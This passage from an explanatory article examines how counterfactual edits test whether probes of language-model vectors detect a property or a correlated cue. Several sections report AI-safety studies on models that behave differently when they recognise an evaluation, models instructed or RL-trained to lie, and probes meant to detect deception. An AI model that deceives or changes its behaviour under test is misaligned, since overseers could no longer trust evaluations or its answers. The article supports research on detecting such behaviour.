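The editing program is not designed to keep sentences plausible. When it changes the woman who gave birth to six babies into a man, it keeps the childbirth, producing *El hombre dio a luz a 6 bebés* ("The man gave birth to 6 babies"). This sentence has masculine grammar but a context that suggests a woman, so it separates grammatical gender from the gender the context suggests. A human editor might have the man adopt the babies instead, but that would restore the correlation between childbirth and feminine nouns that the edit was meant to break.

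A probe might fail on a sentence like this because such sentences are rare in training data and the model's vectors for them may be unusual, not because the probe relies on the mention of childbirth. Many copies are ordinary, including the one about the female programmer, so researchers could compare a probe's accuracy on plausible and implausible copies. A probe that relies on context should do much worse on copies whose context suggests the old gender than on equally odd copies whose context suggests neither gender.

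### How often the edits work

To check the program, Amini and colleagues drew 100 sentences at random, divided evenly between the two corpora, between gender and number, and between the values of each property. A native Spanish speaker judged 73% of the edited sentences grammatical, with a 95% confidence interval from 64% to 82%. The rate was 76% for gender and 70% for number, but with only 50 sentences in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

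An error rate of about one in four is high for a test set, but Amini and colleagues consider it acceptable because natural sentences are complicated and grammar is hard to separate from meaning. Whether it is acceptable depends on the size of the effect a researcher wants to measure.

Suppose a gender probe labels 90% of the originals correctly, does equally well on the successful copies, and gets every faulty copy wrong. With 76% of the edits successful, it would score 0.76 × 90% = 68% on the copies and 79% on the augmented set. If only 64% of the gender edits worked, about the lower end of the 95% interval for 50 sentences, it would still score 74% on the augmented set. The whole-sentence gender probes scored around 60%, so faulty edits alone are unlikely to explain their drop in accuracy. A drop of five or ten points would be much harder to interpret.

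The check also relied on one person's judgment, so we don't know how often a second speaker would have disagreed. The sample had equal numbers of masculine and feminine originals, while five in six of AnCora's focus nouns for gender are masculine. If the program converts nouns of one gender more accurately than the other, the error rate in the full dataset will differ from the sample's.

### Measuring the average effect of gender

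Besides testing probes, researchers can use the pairs to estimate how much gender changes a vector on average, a quantity called the average treatment effect.

Without counterfactuals, the obvious method is to average the vectors of all the masculine nouns in the corpus, average those of all the feminine nouns, and subtract. Amini and colleagues call this the naive estimate:

naive = mean of *r*(masculine, ℓ, *z*) over the masculine sentences − mean of *r*(feminine, ℓ, *z*) over the feminine sentences.

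As before, *r* is the vector, ℓ the focus noun's lemma and *z* the context. The paired estimate uses each sentence twice, once with each gender:

paired = mean of [*r*(masculine, ℓ, *z*) − *r*(feminine, ℓ, *z*)] over all the sentences.

The first term in the brackets is the vector of the masculine version, and the second is the vector of the feminine version, whichever one is the original.

The naive estimate includes the effect of context because masculine and feminine nouns appear in different kinds of sentence. Suppose a corpus has 80 sentences with masculine nouns, none of which mention childbirth, and 20 with feminine nouns, half of which do. Suppose also that one entry of the vector equals *g* + 2*c*, where *g* is 1 for masculine nouns and 0 for feminine ones, and *c* is 1 if the sentence mentions childbirth and 0 otherwise. Changing only the gender always changes this entry by 1.

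The average entry is 1 in the masculine sentences. In the feminine sentences it is 0 + 2 × 0.5, which is also 1. The naive estimate of gender's effect is therefore zero. The paired estimate is 1, because *c* is the same in both sentences of a pair and cancels. If childbirth lowered the entry by 2 instead of raising it, the naive estimate would be 1 − (−1) = 2, twice the true effect.

In general, the naive estimate is the sum of two parts:

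- the average effect of gender in the masculine sentences;
- the mean of *r*(feminine, ℓ, *z*) over the masculine sentences, minus its mean over the feminine sentences.

Every noun in the second part is feminine, so gender cannot cause the difference, which comes entirely from the nouns and contexts that happen to occur with each gender. In the example, the two parts are 1 and −1.

In the causal graph, this extra difference reaches the vector through a back-door path, a route that starts with an arrow into the variable under study. The path runs from gender back to the writer's meaning, then forward through the context and the word forms to the vector. The paired estimate blocks this path by keeping the lemma and context the same within each pair. Amini and colleagues show that the estimate is unbiased if the corpus is a fair sample of the language and each counterfactual is correct. Incorrect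 counterfactuals weaken that guarantee. For example, if an adjective keeps its old gender, the two vectors are more alike than they should be.

### Comparing the two estimates

Amini and colleagues computed both estimates for gender and number in AnCora and GSD, using the vectors at the focus nouns in a multilingual version of BERT, and compared them by cosine similarity. The paired estimates from the two corpora were very similar. Similarities involving the naive estimates were lower, as we would expect if those estimates depend partly on the topics each corpus covers. Balancing the original data did not change these results much.

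Agreement between corpora is good evidence that an estimate is stable, but weaker evidence that it is correct. Amini and colleagues edited both corpora with the same program, so any systematic mistake it made would appear in both.

They also estimated the effects on adjectives and determiners (articles and similar words). The average change in an adjective's vector pointed in nearly the same direction as the change in the focus noun's vector, but the change in a determiner's vector was less similar. So an average effect measured on nouns may not describe how gender changes the words around them.

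In a separate experiment, Amini and colleagues tested whether the average effect holds for individual sentences. They hid a word from a multilingual version of RoBERTa and recorded the probability the model gave to each word that could fill the gap. They then changed the gender or number of the focus noun and recorded the probabilities again. Finally, they adjusted the original sentence's vector by adding or subtracting the average effect, and checked how close this brought the model's probabilities to those for the edited sentence.

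The table gives the mean Jensen–Shannon divergence from the probabilities for the edited sentence. This divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and it is 0 when they are identical.

| Property changed | Hidden word | Original vector | With naive estimate | With paired estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Determiner | 4.85 | 1.09 | 0.67 |
| Gender | Adjective | 2.29 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
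| Gender | Focus noun | 3.75 | 1.74 | 1.53 |
| Number | Determiner | 6.93 | 1.92 | 2.05 |
| Number | Adjective | 5.63 | 2.25 | 2.50 |
| Number | Focus noun | 5.50 | 2.25 | 2.41 |

Both estimates removed more than half of the difference in every row, so a single average captures much of how changing the property affects the model's predictions in a particular sentence.

The advantage of the paired estimate is less clear. It was closer than the naive estimate for gender but slightly further off for number, and both differences are small compared with the variation between sentences. Singular and plural nouns may occur in more similar contexts than masculine and feminine nouns do, which would leave less bias for the pairs to remove.

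The paired method works for any quantity that a model computes from a sentence. In another experiment, Amini and colleagues hid the adjective that described a focus noun and measured how the noun's gender affected RoBERTa's probabilities for 30 adjectives. For each adjective *a*, they took the median over all the pairs of

ln [P(*a* | masculine noun) / P(*a* | feminine noun)].

A value of 0.69 means that the adjective is typically twice as probable with the masculine noun, and a negative value means that it is more probable with the feminine one. The researchers added together the probabilities of an adjective's masculine and feminine forms, such as *hermoso* and *hermosa* ("beautiful"), so that ordinary agreement would not count as bias. RoBERTa assigned a higher probability to "beautiful" with feminine nouns, and to "rich" and "rational" with masculine ones.

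This is evidence that the noun's gender affects RoBERTa's output, but it does not tell us which of the model's internal vectors are responsible.

### Templates and edited vectors

Templates are an older way to make counterfactual pairs. A researcher writes a sentence with a gap and fills the gap with words that differ only in the property being tested. The researcher controls every word, so the risk of a broken sentence is low, but the sentences tend to have similar structures. For example, nearly all the sentences in Winogender, an English dataset for measuring gender bias, are built the same way.

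Amini and colleagues made a Spanish template dataset for comparison by translating Winogender and a similar dataset, WinoBias. One of the English sentences is about a developer who can't communicate with a writer "because he only understands the code". Machine translation often gives each profession its stereotypical gender, whatever the pronoun. To prevent this, the researchers put "handsome" or "pretty" before the noun, so that "the pretty developer" would come out feminine. They also put one of these adjectives before "writer", so that the writer's gender would stay the same in both versions of the sentence while the developer's changed. After removing sentences with the wrong gender, they had 2,740 pairs.

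The average effects from these pairs had low cosine similarity to those from the natural sentences. Amini and colleagues conclude that templates give biased estimates for natural text. The comparison supports caution about applying template results to ordinary sentences, but it can't isolate the effect of using templates, because the template sentences are also translated from English and contain added remarks about people's looks.

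A representation intervention edits the model's vectors instead of the text. For example, it might remove the information a probe uses to identify a word's part of speech. This is useful when no suitable sentence exists, as with a feminine *puente*. However, it is often impossible to make sure the edit changes only the intended property, whereas anyone who knows Spanish can compare two versions of a sentence and see what changed.

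### Counterfactuals for sentiment

Many properties have no agreement rules that a program could follow. To make a negative film review positive, for example, someone has to decide which words make it negative.

In 2020, Divyansh Kaushik, Eduard Hovy and Zachary Lipton paid crowd workers to rewrite about 2,500 IMDB film reviews, reversing the sentiment of each with as few changes as possible. The results included 1,707 rewritten reviews for training and 488 for testing.

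Human rewriting is expensive, so *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) automated it by replacing words with their antonyms. The paper's classifiers predicted sentiment directly from a review's words, not from a language model's vectors, but they had the same problem. The word "free" is common in negative Amazon reviews of Kindle books, such as "This was a free book that sounded boring to me", so a classifier trained on Kindle reviews learns to treat "free" as a sign of a negative review. The counterfactual replaces "boring" with "interesting", keeps "free" and changes the label to positive. If every review containing "free" had a copy like this, the word would be equally common in positive and negative examples.

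The program has to identify "boring" as the word to replace. Wang and Culotta first trained an ordinary classifier and collected the words with large weights. For each word, they then searched for a review with the opposite label that was nearly identical apart from one strongly weighted word. "Fantastic film" and "Terrible film" are a perfect match, which suggests that "fantastic" is responsible for the label. They kept a word if its surrounding text and the corresponding text in its best match had a similarity above 0.95, measured with BERT's vectors.

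That threshold allowed some loose matches, such as "It was a boring read" with "The book was great and long", which scored 0.998. But the matches only served to select words, and the copies kept the rest of the original text.

To find replacements, Wang and Culotta looked up antonyms and accepted only those whose weight in the first classifier had the opposite sign. "Boring" had a weight of −2.59 and "interesting" had one of 0.73, so this pair qualified. When people chose the important words instead, about 50 of them were enough for training on the automatic copies to give accuracy comparable to training on the 1,707 human rewrites.

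Replacing a word with its antonym can produce a fluent sentence with the wrong label. For example, if the program replaces only "boring" in the positive review "The villain is boring, but I liked the film," the new review praises both the villain and the film, but its label changes to negative. In a sentiment test set, each mislabelled copy would lower the score of a probe that identifies the sentiment correctly. A successful gender edit in Spanish avoids this problem because changing *programador* to *programadora* makes the new label correct.

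## Does training a probe on counterfactual data fix the problem?

A standard probe can do badly on an augmented set because the vectors contain little information about the property, or because the probe relies on something else even though the vectors contain that information. To find out which, researchers can train another probe of the same type on augmented data, as Amini and colleagues did for Spanish gender and number, and test both probes on augmented examples that neither has seen.

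Retraining cannot help if the vectors encode only the topic, because every probe will score 50% on the augmented set. If the vectors encode the property, retraining can raise the score, as it did in the eight-point example.

The table below assumes that the standard probe did well on ordinary held-out data.

| Standard probe on augmented data | Retrained probe on augmented data | Reading |
|---|---|---|
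| High | High | The correlation contributed little to the standard probe's score. |
| Low | High | The property was available in the vectors, and the standard probe had failed to isolate it. |
| Low | Low | Much of the standard probe's ordinary score came from context, at least for this type of probe and this amount of data. |
| High | Low | Something probably went wrong in retraining, such as too few examples or mislabelled copies. |

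Real results often fall in between. Suppose the standard probe's accuracy drops from 90% on ordinary data to 60% on augmented data, and the retrained probe reaches 75%. The vectors then contain more information about the property than the standard probe used, but probably less than we would infer from its 90% accuracy.

The retrained probe may also do worse on ordinary data, where the context is still a useful cue. In the earlier example of a vector with one entry for gender and one for topic, retraining would lower accuracy on the originals from 90% to 80%, which would be a sign that the retraining had worked.

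### When the score stays low

A probe can miss a property even after training on examples that differ in nothing else. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) made ten copies of each of a set of maths word problems, identical except for the last digit of one number, and trained probes to predict that digit from the vector at the end of the prompt in four language models. On kinds of problem absent from their training data, ordinary probes scored 12% to 27%, where guessing would score 10%. In a larger experiment with about 45,000 training questions, the best score was 52%.

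Merin then subtracted from each vector the average of its set of ten, which removes whatever the ten copies share. With a pair instead of a set of ten, this would leave Δ/2 for one member and −Δ/2 for the other, where Δ is the difference between their vectors. After the subtraction, the same type of probe scored 79% to 88% on average in three of the models and 92% to 97% in the fourth. The digit had changed the vectors in a similar way from question to question, but the change was too small for ordinary probes to detect among the other differences between questions.

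A low score after retraining is therefore weak evidence that a property is missing, and subtracting the average is a useful follow-up. But subtraction requires every version of the prompt, so it can't be used to identify the property from a new prompt alone. It can also too easily suggest that a property is present. In one of the models, this method identified a colour word from an added, irrelevant sentence 99% to 100% of the time.

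### Evaluation prompts and benchmark format

Evaluation awareness is a language model's ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use. It matters because a model that behaves differently during a test makes the result misleading. Researchers have looked for it by training probes to separate benchmark questions from messages that people send to chatbots. But many benchmark questions have a rigid format, such as four lettered options, and a probe could score well by detecting the format alone.

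Devbunova (2026) tested this in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* with four sets of prompts. The property is whether a prompt is meant for evaluation or deployment (ordinary use), and the correlated feature is the prompt's format.

| Format | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT prompts rewritten as benchmark questions |
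| Casual | Opening lines from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogues | Opening prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations |

The language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote each request, with instructions to keep its content and not to present it as a test. Devbunova used only requests that could sensibly become benchmark questions.

Length was another possible cue, since the median benchmark question had 248 characters and the median ShareGPT prompt had 113. Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 groups by length and drew the same number of ShareGPT prompts for each group. This gave two sets of 1,076 prompts with similar lengths.

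The probes were logistic regressions on the last token's vector in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A standard probe was trained on benchmark-format evaluation prompts and casually worded deployment prompts, the usual contrast in this research. A "paired" probe was trained on all four sets, so each format appeared with each purpose. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

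| Probe | Benchmark, evaluation | Casual, evaluation | Casual, deployment | Benchmark, deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| Paired | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The standard probe is about 99% accurate on the two kinds of prompt it was trained on, but its average accuracy across all four kinds is 51%, compared with 98% for the paired probe. Results at other layers were similar.

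Devbunova also tested the standard probe on ShareGPT prompts rewritten in formal academic prose without the benchmark layout. The probe classified almost none of these as evaluation, so it was responding to the layout and not to a formal tone.

### Purpose or source?

The evidence that the standard probe failed is convincing, because changing the format reversed its classification of nearly every deployment prompt. Devbunova's conclusion that the paired probe learned the underlying concept is much less certain.

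All the deployment prompts came from ShareGPT, and none of the evaluation prompts did. The rewriting changed the format of deployment prompts but did not turn any of them into evaluation prompts. A probe that detected ShareGPT requests in either format would therefore get the same results as one that detected a prompt's purpose.

The casual evaluation prompts make the source explanation more plausible. Devbunova kept only the first line of each MuTual dialogue, which she calls an approximation of the original task. Little in an opening line suggests a test, yet the paired probe classified 100% of these lines as evaluation. The lines were also shorter than the ShareGPT prompts, because only the two sets used for standard training were matched for length. In benchmark format, the probe could have used a different cue, since DeepSeek-V3 wrote all the deployment prompts and none of the evaluation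 prompts.

The paired probe's test prompts came from the same pool as its training prompts, so these cues worked there too. Devbunova also tested both probes on 920 prompts from outside the pool, taken from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench. Neither probe classified any of them as evaluation. This is some evidence that the paired probe is not a general detector of evaluations, but harmful requests in these benchmarks can look like requests from real users, and the model may not have recognised them as tests either.

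A stricter experiment would keep whole sources out of training. If a probe trained with ShareGPT and MuTual still worked on chatbot conversations and test dialogues from other collections, its accuracy would be less likely to come from recognising the source.

### Training on varied styles

Researchers have also tried to make probes for deception more reliable by varying their training data. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Sachin Kumar (2026; not the Kumar of the spuriousness score) studied four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. The models answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to give false answers. Probes used the vector at the last token of the answer to predict which instruction the model had received.

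Kumar reports AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example, here a deceptive one, higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a fully reversed ranking gives 0. Unlike accuracy, AUROC doesn't depend on the classification threshold or how common each label is.

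The probes were nearly perfect on ordinary test data. Kumar then had the models answer in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a robot and a child.

| Model size | AUROC, ordinary answers | Mean AUROC, eight styles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.999 | 0.652 |
| 4 billion | 0.998 | 0.759 |
| 12 billion | 0.999 | 0.609 |
| 27 billion | 1.000 | 0.485 |

Kumar retrained the probes for the 4-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter models on ordinary answers plus four of the styles. On the four styles left out of training, mean AUROC was 0.979 for the smaller model and 0.983 for the larger one. Kumar concludes that the earlier collapse came from narrow training data.

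The two experiments probed the 27-billion-parameter model at different layers, 27 in the first and 34 in the second, which complicates the comparison. Without any training on varied styles, the standard probe averaged 0.485 on the four unseen styles at layer 27 and 0.921 at layer 34. The standard probe for the 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.916 on those styles in the second experiment. At the same layer, varied training added only about 0.06 for either model. It may also have helped indirectly, because Kumar chose the new layer during the augmented training.

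Changing an answer's style also doesn't change the property being probed. A lie told in the style of a pirate is still labelled "deceptive", so training on varied styles discourages a probe from relying on style but leaves other correlations intact. The most important of these is between lying and the instruction to lie. In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model may have given the correct answer anyway. The standard probes separated these examples from honest ones as well as they separated successful lies, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 for both. Kumar accepts that the standard probes probably detect the instruction, and that the retrained probes may do the same.

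Counterfactual pairs for lying would need two examples with the same instruction, one with a false answer and the other with a true answer. A probe that detected the instruction instead of the lie would give both examples the same label and score 50%.

### Truth and the expected answer

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, used a simple game to separate the truth from the expected answer, which can be confounded in standard training data. The prompt states that an access flag is 0 or 1, and the user claims to be the model's ally or its rival. The model is supposed to tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. Swapping only the word "ally" for "rival" changes the expected answer but not the truth.

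The main experiment used Gemma-2-9B, trained by reinforcement learning until it lied on every rival prompt in the evaluation. A probe trained only on ally prompts, however many, cannot distinguish the truth from the expected answer, because the two always agree there (κ = 1). On rival prompts, this probe's AUROC for the true value was 0.006 at the final layer, an almost perfectly reversed ranking. The expected answer is the opposite of the truth on these prompts, so the same scores give an AUROC of 0.994 for the expected answer. Someone who took it for a truth probe could mistake the low AUROC for evidence that the model had hidden or lost the truth.

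A probe trained on both ally and rival prompts had an AUROC of 1.000 for the truth on the same vectors. A weighted sum of the expected answer and the user's role could not produce this score. The expected answer matches the truth for allies and contradicts it for rivals, so its weight would have to be positive for one group and negative for the other. The vectors must have contained something about the flag beyond these two features.

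The probe could have been reading a leftover copy of the number in the prompt, so Jayabahu also tried prompts in which the model had to work out the flag by comparing two quantities. In an instructed version of Gemma-2-9B, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, whereas it could read a stated flag by layer 4. The delay is evidence against simple copying. However, no version of the model lied reliably in this harder game, so the result doesn't show that a model that lies consistently retains a truth it has inferred.

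The two probes in the main experiment also had different amounts of training data, about 350 examples for the ally-only probe and 700 for the other. More data could not have removed the ambiguity, but without a comparison at equal size we can't tell how much of the improvement came from breaking the correlation. Training this way also requires labelled examples of the model lying, which are hard to get if nobody has yet caught the model lying.

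### Matched prompts with different wording

Other researchers build probes from matched prompts that state the property outright. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair tells the model that it is talking to a real user, and the other tells it that it is talking to an AI evaluator. The probe's weights are the average difference between the model's vectors for the two prompts. On separate prompts from a benchmark and from real chatbot conversations, the probe's AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer of each of the six models, though it fell below chance at some layers.

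Matching rules out differences in the rest of the prompt, but the probe can still depend on the wording of the sentence that states the property. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested this by combining six descriptions of an evaluation with six of deployment, keeping the task text identical within each pair. Probes built from different tasks with the same wording had almost identical weights (cosine 0.9995), while the average cosine between probes built with different wording was 0.37. A single pair was enough to recover nearly the same weights, so adding more matched pairs with the same wording would have made almost no difference.

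The wording could reverse a conclusion. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between model size and the probe's score was +0.94 with one description of deployment and −0.82 with another, although the description of evaluation was the same.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found a similar pattern for deception, with the choice of system prompt explaining 70.6% of the variation in probe performance and the choice of training dataset only 2.5%. The paper interprets this as evidence that the probes detect an intention to deceive, whatever the subject. Noël's results suggest a less favorable explanation, because the weights there differed greatly even though all 36 combinations expressed the same contrast between evaluation and deployment.

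Such probes are hard to test without knowing which prompts a model recognises as tests. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation. They tried to predict the symbol from the model's internal vectors before it appeared. Four probes built from contrasting prompts had median AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.56 across four datasets, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The best of six probes trained on the model's written reasoning reached 0.661.

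One of the contrast-based probes did score 0.931 on one dataset. Prompts in that dataset began with either "Answer" or "Make", and this first word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. The probes may have done poorly in general partly because Donnelly and colleagues built them on the original model and applied them to the retrained one. The symbol is also an imperfect label, since it appeared mostly on exam-like questions.

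### Cues left by the editing

Researchers can break a correlation by varying the context only if they have thought of the correlated feature. Devbunova varied format and length but not the source of the prompts. A simple way to look for remaining cues is to train a classifier on the prompts' words alone, with no information from a language model. Noël did this for 400 prompts that several studies of evaluation awareness had used, and the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "would" were typical of the evaluation prompts.

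A probe retrained on data in which researchers edited the property itself can still rely on words that must change with that property, such as the article before a Spanish noun.

Editing can add new cues. Some of Devbunova's rewritten prompts at first included an "Answer:" field that DeepSeek-V3 had filled in. The standard probe classified 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation before Devbunova removed these fields, and 94% to 95% afterwards. The filled-in answers had made the probe look less dependent on format than it was.

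Mistakes in the copies can also raise a retrained probe's accuracy. Because most of the originals in the AnCora gender data are masculine, 1,029 of the 1,232 feminine examples in the augmented set are edited copies, compared with 203 of the 1,232 masculine ones. If 24% of the copies are ungrammatical, as in the manual check, and the vectors reflect this, a probe could label every ungrammatical sentence "feminine" and the rest "masculine", and be right 58% of the time without detecting gender. If it could detect every edited sentence and labelled those "feminine" instead, it would score 83.5%.

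This cue exists only because copies are more common in one class. Researchers can remove it by starting with equal numbers of masculine and feminine originals, as long as the edits fail equally often in both directions.

A more obvious problem with pairs that state the property openly is that the probe may detect the statement instead of the property. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes pairs in which the system prompt tells the model to be honest or deceptive and the rest of the text is the same. To keep the probe from detecting the instruction directly, the researchers gave it only the vectors from the model's reply. But those vectors also depend on the earlier words, so the probe may still detect the instruction indirectly.

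### Keeping related examples together

A random split can put one member of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set. If the edit changed the property, this tends to make the probe's score too low. Relative to the dataset mean, the original's vector is **c** + **p** and the copy's is **c** − **p**, where **c** is the average of the two and **p** is half the difference between them.

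The weights of a typical linear probe are a sum of its training vectors, each multiplied by a positive or negative number depending on its label. If the original is in the training set, its contribution to the copy's score is proportional to

(**c** + **p**)·(**c** − **p**) = |**c**|² − |**p**|².

When the context takes up more of the vector than the property does, this quantity is positive and pushes the copy towards the original's label, which is wrong for the copy.

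If the edit changed only the context, both examples have the same label. Test accuracy can then be too high instead, because a probe can memorise a prompt during training and get its rewritten version right in the test. This could have happened in Devbunova's paired training, where a ShareGPT prompt and its benchmark version both count as deployment and the test set was an ordinary 20% of the pool.

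The solution is to group related examples by what they share and keep each group on one side of the train-test split. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* keeps both versions of a fact on the same side, and Merin does the same with all problems built from one template. For Spanish gender, researchers could keep all examples of a noun on one side. Otherwise a probe might memorise that *programadora* is feminine without detecting what feminine nouns have in common.

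## Where else has probe accuracy fallen once a correlation was broken?

Researchers have reported similar failures in probes for syntax, truth, deception, and author age and gender. Some used a targeted test, which breaks the link between the property and one suspected cue but leaves the rest of the input unchanged, much as the Spanish edits do. If accuracy falls, the probe probably relied on that cue. Others tested the probe on a different dataset, which is called a general distribution shift. Topic, vocabulary, length and labelling can then all change at once, so a fall in accuracy doesn't identify the cue the probe relied on.

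### Syntax without meaning

A syntactic probe predicts which words in a sentence are grammatically linked. In "The dog chases the ball", both "dog" and "ball" are linked to "chases". A probe could guess these links from meaning alone, since dogs often chase balls.

To remove that cue, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the test sentences of an English treebank with pseudowords, which look like English but mean nothing. Each pseudoword had the same part of speech and inflection as the word it replaced, and a word stayed unchanged if their list of 1,361 pseudowords had no match. They called the results Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. For example, "The dog chases the ball" might become "The prool strebs the glathe". The correct links are the same in both versions, so a probe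 that detects only syntax should do equally well on both.

The probes were trained on vectors that the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 produced for ordinary sentences. One of them, the perceptron probe, outputs a complete set of links for a sentence. Its unlabelled undirected attachment score (UUAS) is the percentage of correct links that it finds. On the Jabberwocky sentences, UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points across the three models.

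The other probe, the structural probe, predicts how many links separate each pair of words. Its score is the rank correlation between the predicted and correct distances, which is 1 if the probe puts all the pairs in the right order. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell compared the probe with a baseline that ignores the words and always outputs the links most common in sentences of the same length.

| Model | Lead over baseline, ordinary sentences | Lead over baseline, Jabberwocky | Reduction |
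|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.078 | 0.037 | 53% |
| RoBERTa | 0.074 | 0.017 | 77% |

The baseline scores the same on both sets, so the leads shrank only because the probe's scores fell. The scores fell by 0.041 and 0.057, and the percentages are large partly because the leads were small to begin with. GPT-2 scored 0.580 on the Jabberwocky sentences, slightly below the 0.584 of a baseline that links each word to the next.

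With the perceptron probe, all three models still beat every baseline, and BERT was 20.4 points ahead of a baseline built from static word embeddings and word positions. This lead is limited evidence of syntactic knowledge, because the task is much simpler than full grammatical analysis. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible sets of links, some far more common than others. If the probe also had to give each link a direction and a grammatical label, there would be more than a billion possibilities.

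Pseudowords are also unfamiliar to the models, so some of the drop may come from worse vectors and not from the loss of meaning. When a model split a word into pieces, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used only the first piece's vector, and models probably split pseudowords more often than real words. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so that vector contains nothing about the later pieces, including an ending that might mark the word as a verb. Nonsense made of real words, such as Noam Chomsky's "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously", would avoid most of the problem.

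Hall Maudslay and Cotterell drew no conclusion about how much syntax BERT encodes. They argued that a fair test would also train the probes on Jabberwocky sentences, but they had too few pseudowords to do this.

### Truth and the word "not"

A truth probe takes a model's vector for a statement and predicts whether the statement is true. Researchers often train these probes on simple affirmative statements, some true, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and some false because they name the wrong country. In such a set, a statement is true exactly when the city and the country belong together.

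Adding "not" reverses the relationship between matching place names and truth. "The city of Paris is not in France" names a city and the country it belongs to, but it is false. Negation changes the label while keeping the place names, so a statement and its negation are close to a counterfactual pair. A probe that detected only whether the places match would have an AUROC of 1 on affirmative statements and 0 on negated ones.

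In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann evaluated two methods for reading a model's beliefs from its internal states and reported that both "fail to generalize in very basic ways". For example, truth classifiers designed by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell did not work on negated statements. Marks and Tegmark found in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) that training probes on statements together with their opposites made them work better on other negated statements.

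Newer experiments show that the failure depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on affirmative statements about cities at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on held-out affirmative statements. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had AUROCs close to 0, while those from the middle layers did well.

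A simple model shows how the reversal can happen. Let *y* be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *s* be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The product *ys* is then 1 whenever the city and country match. Suppose that the part of the vector related to truth is

*y***g** + *ys***m**,

where **g** is a direction for truth in general and **m** is a direction for a match between the places, perpendicular to **g**. In affirmative statements *s* is always 1, so the two directions always occur together, and a probe that subtracts the average false vector from the average true one gets weights proportional to **g** + **m**. A negated statement has *s* = −1, so its score is proportional to

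*y*(**g** + **m**)·(**g** − **m**) = *y*(|**g**|² − |**m**|²).

If **m** is longer than **g**, the probe ranks the negated statements backwards. If **g** is longer, it ranks them correctly, although it still gives weight to **m**.

The measurements fit this account. At layer 7, the direction for a match explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and in later layers the general direction dominated. Poulis and colleagues used logistic regression, so the formula only approximates their probes.

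Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that probe failures depend more on the language model than on the probing methods, which Levinstein and Herrmann had blamed. They trained four types of probe on affirmative statements about each of six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B, worked on four for Llama-3.1-8B, and worked on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the most capable model in the study. With the more capable models, the type of probe made little difference.

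The trend is plausible, but the study set a low standard by counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. It also tested only one layer of each model. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this was layer 13, next to the layer where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions about equally strong. The failures on two topics might therefore disappear a few layers later.

Bao and colleagues also tested probes on pairs of affirmative statements joined by "and" or "or", and all the probes passed. This is a weaker test than negation because it doesn't break the correlation between truth and matching. A probe that only counted matching places would rank true "and" statements, which have two matches, above false ones, which have one or none. It would also rank true "or" statements, which have at least one match, above false ones, which have none.

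A model's training can change the result too. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested two models, OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 8B, before and after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues. Probes trained on simple geographic statements ranked negated ones largely backwards before fine-tuning, with AUROCs of about 0.18 for OLMo and 0.16 for Apertus. After fine-tuning, the figures were 0.69 and 0.98. (Laubrock reports a related measure, *d*′, which converts directly to AUROC.)

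Probes trained on the negated statements had an AUROC of 1 even before fine-tuning. Laubrock takes this as evidence that the vectors already combined the geographic fact with the negation. But in a set of only negated statements, truth again correlates perfectly with whether the places match, this time in the opposite direction. A probe could reach an AUROC of 1 by detecting a match and answering "false". A single linear probe that classified both affirmative and negated statements correctly would be stronger evidence, because whether the places match would no longer predict whether a statement is true.

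### Truth and obedience

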